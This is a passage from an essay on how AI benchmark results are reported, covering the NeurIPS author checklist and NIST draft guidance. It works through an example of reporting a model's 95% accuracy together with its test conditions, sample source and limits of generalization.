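Checklists exist already, and their effect is uncertain. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has authors confirm that their claims "reflect how much the results can be expected to generalize to other settings". It also tells them to point out strong assumptions and how robust the results are when those fail. The answers can be short. For the question about claims, *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) answers "Yes" and points to two sections of the paper. That may be adequate for this paper, but an author who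 had never thought about deployment could fill in the form the same way. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an early 2026 call for comments on draft guidance, said that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

A better report of the 95% score could state, in about four sentences, that a named version of the model, with web search off, answered 1,900 of 2,000 questions correctly in October 2026. It would add that the questions were drawn at random from those that users sent to three public libraries in 2025, and were kept private. It would give an expected accuracy of between 92% and 98% on further questions from that source, and state that the model had not been tested on questions from other libraries or later years. A librarian in another city could then judge how similar the local questions are, and would know to start by labeling a few hundred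 of them.
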